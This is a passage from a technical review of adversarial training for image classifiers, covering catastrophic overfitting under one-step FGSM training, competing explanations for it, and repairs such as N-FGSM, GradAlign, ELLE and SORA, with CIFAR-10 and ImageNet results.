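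Tramèr and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that bounds the loss under a future attack. The bound is the loss on the training attacks, plus a term for how much the future attack differs from them and further terms that shrink as the training set grows. The theorem is therefore useful against attackers who resemble the fixed networks but gives little assurance against others.

An attacker can make multi-step examples transfer better by crafting them on a substitute network trained with the same defence. Na and colleagues tested this on an ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 16. The network was 77.9% accurate on examples from an ordinary network, but 55.8% accurate on examples from another ensemble-trained network. They had also found that multi-step examples transferred much better between two networks trained only on one-step attacks than from an undefended network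 to a defended one. So the low transfer rates that had reassured Kurakin and colleagues don't hold when the attacker copies the defence. On ImageNet, however, Tramèr and colleagues found that one of their ensemble-trained networks withstood perturbations from another, so this risk seems to vary with the setting.

White-box attacks remained effective against networks trained with ensemble training. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues found that random-step and multi-step attacks caused about the same error rates with ensemble training as without it. Vivek and Babu trained three ensemble versions of a CIFAR-10 network, and 20 steps of PGD reduced the networks' accuracy to between 0.9% and 7.1%. A PGD-trained network of the same design kept 47.9% accuracy. On MNIST, all three ensemble versions fell below 0.5%.

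The method helps somewhat at smaller budgets. With a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, Na and colleagues measured 9.2% accuracy under a multi-step attack for a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks, and 21.1% for an ensemble-trained one. Accuracy rose to 33.4% when they trained on multi-step examples taken from a network that had already been through adversarial training. The last two methods lowered accuracy under one-step attacks.

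Networks fail differently against white-box attacks after ensemble training, because much of the gradient masking has gone. One-step training had reduced the approximation ratio of Inception v3 from 19% to 7%, but the ratio was 13% after ensemble training with two fixed networks and 18% with three. Two gradient steps were once again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step. However, the undefended network had a ratio of 19% and no robustness, so a high ratio doesn't show that a network is robust. An attacker can choose perturbations using the same informative gradient that lets the defender measure the network's vulnerability.

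## Why does robustness collapse suddenly during training?

Most of the 0% figures for FGSM training describe networks at the end of training. Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy under PGD during training and found that FGSM training often works for a while. Their CIFAR-10 network became moderately robust at a budget of 8/255, then abruptly lost all of its robustness, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the collapse left a network with 38.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.0% after the full run.

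Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the training attack. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training data and badly on new data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) produced the same collapse without FGSM, using a one-step version of DeepFool, which moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary.

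Researchers distinguish this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust accuracy on test images that also affects PGD training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports a 200-epoch run in which robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% and ended at 42.5%. For consistency, Pan counts a collapse only when robust accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

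### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches, and found the fall took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose throughout. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs with different random seeds.

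Another recording, with a checkpoint every 100 batches, shows how little of this is visible from inside the training loop:

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A drop in the cosine gives some warning of the collapse. In smoothed curves from three runs, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Smoothing may make that decline look more gradual than it was, since the cosine in the table was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the collapse.

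Individual images also become vulnerable at different times. Of the images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images had smaller margins on clean inputs, where the margin is the score of the right label minus the highest other score. In a separately trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

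*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found a related pattern by grouping CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and training on each group separately. As the attack's step size increased, networks trained on the groups with large gradients lost their robustness first. The two findings fit together if networks behave like logistic regression, where the gradient grows as the margin shrinks.

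### Corners and step length

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM training fails because nearly all its perturbations are at corners of the allowed box, and that a random start helps by placing some perturbations in the interior. If this were right, the collapse would be a direct result of the narrow attacker that FGSM assumes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the idea by restricting PGD training to corners. They ran ten steps of PGD and then moved each pixel's perturbation to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The resulting networks had 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM training. A network can therefore become robust without training on points inside the box, if the attack picks harmful corners.

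They proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Curvature affects a shorter perturbation less. With a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clipping, its typical Euclidean length is about 89% of FGSM's, equivalent to a plain FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. Training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step. All three runs used early stopping.

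Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation either, because a later method avoids the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation whenever the input gradient is constant within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

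$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the formula compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The value is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the box.

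In one CIFAR-10 run, robustness collapsed around epoch 23. Within an epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD for more than 20 epochs.

Random initial weights help explain this good start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, in the limit of many filters and image patches. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

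A single filter can destroy a trained network's gradient alignment. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports that a one-layer network with four filters, trained at a perturbation budget of 10/255, collapsed in the same way as a deep network. One filter had come to resemble a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

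The filter acts through the ReLU units, which contribute to the gradient only when they are active. On a clean image, the Laplace-like filter's output was mostly negative, so few of its units were active. Slight noise turned nearly half of them on. If all units carry equal weight, the alignment for a single filter is

$$\frac{\text{units active in both}}{\sqrt{\text{units active on the clean image}\times\text{units active on the noisy image}}}$$

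Suppose 20 of 1,000 units are active on the clean image and 500 on the noisy one. Even if all 20 stay active, the alignment is only $20/\sqrt{20\times 500} = 0.2$.

In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse. Pan looked for a local fault in a collapsed ResNet-18 by taking the weight tensors that had changed most and restoring their earlier values. This raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage in deep networks seems to be spread across many weights.

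Penalising low gradient alignment during training prevented the collapse, even in runs of 200 epochs, which is good evidence that the loss of linearity is a necessary step. But as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues object, this does not explain why the network becomes so nonlinear.

### Shorter steps that fool the network

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports that a collapsed network often classifies an image correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassifies it after a shorter step in the same direction. The cubic loss discussed earlier likewise rises and then falls along the FGSM step.

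They call the effect decision boundary distortion. With $\delta$ for the full attack step and $f$ for the network's predicted label, they measure

$$d = \Pr\left[\,f(x+k\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } 0<k<1 \;\middle|\; f(x)=y,\; f(x+\delta)=y\,\right]$$

and estimate it by trying 100 points along each step.

The timing of the distortion supports this account. In a 200-epoch run with a random start, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned at once. Distortion came back after about epoch 72, and the network never recovered. Two networks trained with multi-step attacks had no distortion at any point. Distortion and vulnerability appeared and disappeared together, which is stronger evidence than a single coincidence at the moment of collapse.

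Two other measurements are consistent with this explanation. After the collapse, the perturbations that PGD found became smaller on average, as expected if the most harmful points had moved inside the box. The squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the step's fixed length, not its direction. To test this, they kept the one-step direction but checked a few intermediate lengths for each image, and trained on the shortest one that fooled the network. Training no longer collapsed. Because this method also shortens the average perturbation, they ran a control that gave every image the same perturbation size, matched to the method's average in each epoch. The control collapsed, so reducing the average perturbation was not enough without adjusting the length for each image.

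### Features planted in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked what a network gains from becoming so nonlinear. They suspected that robust features are hard to learn and that the collapse lets a network avoid them. Nobody can cleanly separate robust from non-robust features in real photographs, so they added a feature of their own:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

Each class $y$ has its own pattern $v(y)$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, and $\beta$ sets the pattern's strength. The patterns identify the class perfectly, and a linear classifier could learn them.

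FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 did not collapse in this setting at attack budgets $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 or 6/255. With the patterns added, whether it collapsed depended on how their strength $\beta$ compared with $\varepsilon$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the patterns changed little because the network did not use them. When $\beta$ was much larger, the network became very robust because the attack could not erase the patterns. When $\beta$ was close to $\varepsilon$, accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

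At $\beta = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon = 6/255$, the attacker can reduce the pattern to a strength of 2/255 but can't reverse it. The image's own light and dark areas can easily mask a pattern that faint. The pattern is then very reliable for classifying clean images but unreliable for attacked ones, so a robust classifier must combine it with the image's original content.

Tests on images with the right pattern, no pattern, and the pattern of a different class showed which information each network used. An ordinarily trained network relied on the pattern alone. It was almost perfect with the right pattern, no better than chance without one, and almost always wrong with another class's pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. The FGSM-trained network also used both until its robustness collapsed around epoch 8, after which it behaved much like the ordinarily trained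 one.

One explanation is that catastrophic overfitting is a learning shortcut. Under an effective attack, a network that depends on an easily learned but fragile feature has a high training loss. If the loss surface curves so that FGSM misses the harmful perturbations, the network can use that feature and still keep its training loss low.

This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers caused the collapse instead of only observing it. They repeated it on four other image datasets, with a larger network, and with a Euclidean budget. The evidence is weaker for natural patterns than for planted ones. Robustness also collapses on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where nothing has been planted, and the experiment doesn't identify which natural features play the same role.

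### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the choice of norm. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget collapsed, while training with an $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) budget did not. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, which they measure with

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

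This participation ratio, adapted from quantum physics, is roughly the number of entries that contribute to the gradient $g$. It is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and $n$ if all $n$ entries are equally large. In the logistic regression example it is 2.33 out of a possible 3.

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/n}$. If 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values had equally large gradient components and the rest had components close to zero, the cosine would be 0.10. FGSM would still move the other 3,042 values by the full $\varepsilon$, in directions that a tiny change in the gradient could reverse, while an $\ell_2$ attack would barely change them.

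The participation ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began. This shows that the gradient became concentrated as robustness collapsed, but not that the concentration came first. Mehouachi and Jabari also report a drop in what they call the entropy gap, but that gap is zero for a perfectly even gradient, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself indicate concentration.

Their comparison of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms also varies the size of the perturbation. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, almost 14 times their $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255 (about 0.13).

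Their experiments with norms between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ have the same problem. Lower values of $p$ prevented the collapse, but they also shortened the step. With the same $\varepsilon$, an $\ell_{16}$ step is at most 61% as long as an FGSM step, or about as long as an FGSM step at 4.8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to about 6/255 on a smaller network. Training with each norm at the same Euclidean step length would show whether concentration matters separately from length.

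An $\ell_2$ budget does not always prevent the collapse, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced it under one. The budget at which FGSM training fails also varies between set-ups. At 6/255 on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with a random start collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM training survived. Mehouachi and Jabari reported the opposite ordering for networks with pretrained weights, with 16.5% accuracy under PGD for the random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM.

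### Forgetting what classes share

Wei and colleagues studied features that help identify more than one class, such as wheels for cars and trucks. A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. For each class, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the score on attacked images, then compared classes by the cosine similarity of these contributions. Their measure adds up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes, so its maximum for ten classes is 90.

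In PGD training, the measure fell from 25.6 at the most robust epoch to 9.0 at the end. It was 2.1 after a collapse in one-step training. Wei and colleagues conclude that the network had almost completely forgotten the shared features.

They attribute the slow decline in PGD training to the loss that such features add. Wheels raise the truck score on a picture of a car, so once the loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying on wheels less. This effect is gradual and doesn't explain why a network would lose nearly all of these features within an epoch. The low value may also be a consequence of the collapse, because the measure uses attacked images and a collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of them.

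The result fits the planted-feature experiments. Ordinarily trained networks also score far lower on this measure than adversarially trained ones, so in both studies the network reverts to something like an ordinarily trained one.

### Perturbations that act as triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some of the training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that FGSM perturbations come to work like such patterns. On this account, the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation, using a separate pathway from the one for ordinary images. This explanation of the collapse extends the idea of label leaking.

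To test this explanation, researchers tried to remove the part of the perturbation that images of the same class share. During training, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average. At a budget of 16/255, adding this term to training with a random start prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0.0% to 34.0%.

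Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than a correlation, but the added term may also affect the curvature of the loss. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a healthy network but overlapped in a collapsed one. This does not fit the account easily, because one would expect triggers that reveal the class to make the perturbations more distinct. They take the overlap as a sign that the separate pathway dominates the gradient, and suppose that a fainter class-specific component remains.

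### Weight drift that the loss barely registers

Pan asks why training doesn't undo the damage. The experiment compares the network's current weights with their exponential moving average, a running average in which recent values count most. In the run with plain FGSM, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights collapsed. Pan took 12 pairs of averaged weights $\bar{w}$ and current weights $w$, saved 100 batches apart around the collapse, and evaluated networks on the straight line between them:

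$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At each point, Pan computed a new training attack for that network and recorded both the training loss and the accuracy under ten-step PGD.

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line, and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the averaged end. For pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% along the same line, mostly beyond $\alpha = 0.6$. Because no region of high loss separates the robust network from the collapsed one, training does little to stop the weights from moving in this direction, and Pan argues that noise in the updates can move them.

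Two technical details affect how strong this evidence is. The averaged network performs at chance level unless the statistics for its batch normalisation layers are recomputed. The training also used label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the right label with a lower one. At the strength of 0.4 used in these runs, even a perfect classifier would have a loss of around 1.5, while guessing all ten classes equally gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 2 is 0.15, or almost a fifth of the range between those two values. The training loss would then be less flat along the path than the percentage suggests, though still much flatter than robustness.

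When training uses plain FGSM, the moving average of the weights also loses its robustness eventually. Pan found that resetting the weights to their average did not prevent this, because the weights drift with a persistent bias that carries the average along. Random noise alone would not produce a bias, so something must be pushing the weights towards the collapse.

### Which accounts conflict

Many of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. Low gradient alignment and distorted decision boundaries are both signs that the loss is curved within the perturbation budget. The shortcut account gives a reason why training produces this curvature, and Pan's flat path explains why training doesn't correct it afterwards.

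The explanations differ on whether the weights are pulled into the collapse or drift into it at random. A shortcut should pull the weights because it lets the network use easy features, while Pan describes a sideways drift that doesn't improve training loss. The three plain FGSM runs that collapsed within two epochs of one another suggest a pull. A more elaborate training method in the same paper collapsed in two of four runs, which looks more like chance. One could test this by copying a healthy network shortly before its collapse and continuing each copy with the training images in a different order. The copies would move in similar directions at similar times if the weights are being pulled, but would scatter if the drift is random.

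The shortcut account of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues places the easy information in the images, while the trigger account of Zhao and colleagues places it in the perturbations. Adding the perturbation computed for a picture of a dog to a picture of a cat would help to distinguish the two accounts. If the collapsed network tends to classify the result as a dog, it is using information in the perturbation. If it classifies perturbed cats as cats as often as it does clean ones, the perturbation has become harmless.

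Kim and colleagues argue that the attack's direction remains useful and only its length is wrong. Pan's cosine of zero suggests that the direction fails too, though multi-step attacks can turn away from the FGSM direction for several reasons. Searching every length along the FGSM direction at closely spaced checkpoints would show which fails first. If an FGSM step of the best length were still nearly as damaging as PGD when the collapse began, a wrong length would be enough to start the collapse.

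Researchers also disagree about where in the network the problem occurs. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that early layers become distorted sooner and more severely, while Pan found the largest weight changes in late layers. Both could be right, since a small change to an early filter affects every layer after it. Restoring the early and late layers separately would show which matter more for robustness.

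### When the attack no longer does anything

When robustness collapses, the network moves from a robust solution to the degenerate kind that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which harmful perturbations exist but the one-step attack misses them. Pan's measurements suggest that the collapsed network is not at a separate minimum, because it has a similar training loss to the robust network and a path of nearly constant loss connects the two.

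By the end of the collapse, the training attack is almost harmless. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD still broke the network. The training loop still adds perturbations, but the network is in effect training on clean images. This would explain why its clean accuracy rises and why it comes to resemble an ordinarily trained network.

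Robustness may collapse quickly because training on a weaker attack does less to keep the network robust, so later updates can weaken the attack further. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* attributes the collapse to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. This matrix determines how much the input gradient changes when the weights change. When it is large, one ordinary update can redirect the attack on many pixels.

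A collapsed network can recover if the attack starts to find harmful perturbations again. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, which restored robustness. The paper argues that a random start helps similarly by occasionally giving the attack a useful direction after a collapse has begun. A random start does this less often late in training, which may be why the network that Kim and colleagues followed recovered from its first collapse but not its second.

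## Can one-step training be repaired without losing its speed?

Plain FGSM training needs two forward-backward passes per batch and ten-step PGD training needs eleven, so a repair can take somewhat longer than FGSM and still save most of the time. Adding a second gradient step would raise the count only to three, so a more complicated repair has to improve on two-step training. Most proposals keep the single step and change where the attack starts, how sharply the loss may curve, how far each pixel moves, or what happens to the weights once robustness begins to fall.

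### Changing the starting point

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, doubles the noise in the random start of Wong and colleagues and drops the clipping:

$$\delta = \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$$

With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, N-FGSM can move a pixel by as much as 24, so the network trains on many images outside the threat model. Like the random start, N-FGSM needs no more passes than plain FGSM.

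Other methods begin where an earlier attack ended. FGSM-PGI, also from 2022, starts from perturbations recorded earlier in training. In the simplest version of this idea, the attack on an image in epoch $t$ continues from that image's perturbation in the epoch before:

$$\delta^{t} = \Pi\left(\delta^{t-1} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\right)\right)$$

The single steps taken in successive epochs then add up to something like a multi-step attack, although the network changes between steps. Storing the perturbations requires extra memory. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and one stored perturbation for each takes about 4.9 gigabytes. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 gigabytes on this dataset, compared with 4.6 for N-FGSM.

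"Free" adversarial training avoids storing a perturbation for each image by carrying the perturbation over from one batch to the next, even though the images differ. It also repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights.

### Penalising curvature

A penalty on curvature should keep the one-step attack effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their gradient alignment measure into such a penalty, called GradAlign. Their training loss is

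$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

with $\eta$ uniform within the budget and $\lambda = 0.2$ as the usual setting on CIFAR-10. To lower the penalty, training has to differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through a backward pass. That is slow. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, compared with 1,902 for the random start. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than multi-step training.

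ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares losses instead of gradients. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a third point between them, $x_c = (1-t)x_a + t x_b$, with $t$ uniform between 0 and 1. The penalty is a multiple of

$$\left[L(\theta,x_c,y) - (1-t)\,L(\theta,x_a,y) - t\,L(\theta,x_b,y)\right]^2$$

which is zero if the loss follows a straight line from $x_a$ to $x_b$. Take the cubic loss on which FGSM went the wrong way, $1 + 0.2\delta - \delta^3$, with end points at $-1$ and $1$. At $t = 0.25$ the point between them is $-0.5$, where the loss is 1.025. The straight line predicts 1.4, so the squared error is 0.14. At $t = 0.5$ the line and the curve happen to agree, so a method that always tested the midpoint would miss this curve entirely.

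ELLE took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10, but its penalty can grow enormous. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports values such as $10^{20}$ on wide residual networks, where numerical overflow often ended training.

### Changing the step

The step of Mehouachi and Jabari is the best one for a linear loss under an $\ell_p$ budget:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q} = 1$$

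The power applies to each entry separately. Setting $q = 1$ gives FGSM, and $q = 2$ gives a step along the gradient itself. For $q$ between 1 and 2, pixels with small gradients move less than the others.

The adaptive version chooses $q$ from the gradient. Let $\phi$ be the angle between $g$ and its sign, which widens as the gradient concentrates in fewer pixels. Then

$$q = 1 + \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\phi)}{\cos\phi} - 1\right)$$

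where $\beta$ is a small constant. With $\rho_i = |g_i|/\|g\|_1$, the entropy gap $\Delta H$ is the plain average of $-\ln\rho_i$ minus the average weighted by $\rho_i$. In the logistic regression example, $\phi$ is 28 degrees and $\Delta H$ is 0.30. With $\beta = 0.1$ the formula gives $q \approx 1.08$, or $p \approx 13$, and the three entries move by 0.24, 0.23 and 0.21 instead of 0.25 each. The calculation adds almost nothing to the training time.

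SORA fits the step to the curvature of the loss. Along the FGSM direction $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, a step of size $a$ changes the loss by about $a\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12 a^2 s^\top H s$. If the curvature is negative, this peaks at $a^* = -\|g\|_1/(s^\top H s)$. Computing the Hessian $H$ would be far too slow, but the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image contains the same information, since $g' \approx g + aHs$. Substituting gives

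$$a^* = \frac{a}{1 - s^\top g'/\|g\|_1}$$

The backward pass that updates the weights also produces $g'$ if it continues one layer further, to the input. In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss had a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −100, and FGSM overshot the peak. A trial step of 0.005 halves the slope, and the formula gives $0.005/(1-0.5) = 0.01$, exactly where the peak is.

Because $g'$ is known only after the attack on a batch is over, Teymourian and colleagues keep a running average $v$ of the ratio $s^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ and use it for the next batch. They also fix the numerator, which gives the rule $a^* = \min(2\varepsilon,\; 0.02/(1-v))$, and add a random step between 0 and $a^*$ to each pixel after a random start. With a fixed numerator, the formula no longer locates the peak and is better understood as a rule that shortens the steps when the loss curves. At a budget of 8/255,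 the steps shorten once $v$ falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, $v$ almost never fell that low, and $a^*$ stayed at its maximum after the first few batches.

The same two gradients give an early warning of collapse without extra computation. In one FGSM run, the cosine similarity between them began to drop at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. A training loop could switch to PGD for a few batches when it detects such a drop.

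### Resetting the weights

Pan keeps the attack unchanged and modifies the weights. The method keeps a running average of the weights $w$, $\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$, which covers roughly the last five epochs at 383 batches per epoch. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method replaces $w$ with $\bar w$. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run may have at most five resets.

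The reset needs an average that stays robust, so Pan combines it with a different training loss. Let $z_c$ be the network's class scores for a clean image and $z_a$ its scores for the attacked version, and let $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect these for a batch of $B$ images. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

where CE is cross-entropy and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The network learns the labels from clean images only. The attack enters through the two penalties, which discourage the scores from changing under it. This takes three forward passes per batch.

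Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two averaged 50.7%. With resets, all four finished between 50.2% and 50.6%. The timing of the reset matters. On one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Pan chose 8 because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from the averaged weights, and the detector only determines when to reset.

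### Why random starts help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations. For $n$ pixel values and a step of size $a$, they prove that the average Euclidean length of the clipped perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

The bound grows with the step size $a$ and reaches $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, the length of an FGSM perturbation, at $a = 2\varepsilon$, where clipping leaves every pixel changed by exactly $\varepsilon$. This explanation fits Wong and colleagues' finding that training with a random start also collapses when the step is too large.

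N-FGSM does not fit this pattern. Its noise has a mean square of $\tfrac43\varepsilon^2$ per pixel and its step adds $\varepsilon^2$, so if the two are uncorrelated, the root-mean-square change to a pixel is $\sqrt{7/3}\,\varepsilon$, or about $1.53\varepsilon$. Measured from the noisy image, where the attack computes its gradient, the change is still a full $\varepsilon$, as in FGSM. Yet N-FGSM works better than the clipped random start, which fails. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, Teymourian and colleagues measured 45.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 0.0% for the random start.

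They attribute the difference to variety in the perturbations. One of their collapsed networks, trained with FGSM at 8/255, classified 91% of images correctly after an FGSM step of 5/255 but only 38% after a step of 3/255. A network trained only on steps of one size can fit its loss to that size, and varying the perturbation should make this harder. They add that doubling the noise range on CIFAR-10 multiplies the volume of possible starting points by $2^{3072}$. This volume argument is weak because the network still trains on only one perturbation of each image per epoch. The rest of the explanation is plausible, and their tuning experiments allow a partial test of it.

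They trained models with N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, varying the amount of noise and the step size. The typical change per pixel in this table is calculated as before.

| Largest noise | Step | Typical change per pixel | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1.15\varepsilon$ | 0.8% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $1.53\varepsilon$ | 18.8% |
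| $3\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $2.00\varepsilon$ | 20.6% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $2.31\varepsilon$ | 1.2% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | $0.75\varepsilon$ | $1.38\varepsilon$ | 27.6% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | $0.5\varepsilon$ | $1.26\varepsilon$ | 37.1% |

When the step was fixed at $\varepsilon$, more noise made the network more robust, even though the perturbations became longer. Shorter steps also made it more robust when the noise was fixed at $2\varepsilon$. So both sides seem to have found a real effect. Robustness probably depends on the length of the gradient step, not of the whole perturbation, and separately on the noise. These experiments were small and used a dataset where N-FGSM gives erratic results, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Shortening the step also makes the network less robust where collapse isn't a threat. On CIFAR-10, halving it reduced accuracy under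 PGD from 48.7% to 39.8%.

It is unclear whether noise helps by varying the attack or by smoothing the loss, which training on heavily perturbed images might do. One could test this by giving each image a single large noise pattern and reusing it in every epoch. If training still worked, varying the attack would not be the reason noise helps.

An ablation of SORA on PathMNIST suggests that variety in the step size, at least, adds little. Removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training succeeded with perturbations only at the corners of the box, which suggests that spreading perturbations through the interior does not help when the attack reliably finds harmful ones. Spreading them seems to help one-step training because the attack is weak and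 the network can learn to evade it.

### Accuracy and cost beside multi-step training

Pan and Yao's benchmark allows a fair comparison because every method is trained for 100 epochs with the same settings. Pan followed its protocol and reused its published results. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. LIET, a 2025 method, is designed to keep label information out of the attack, and NuAT uses a nuclear-norm penalty like Pan's.

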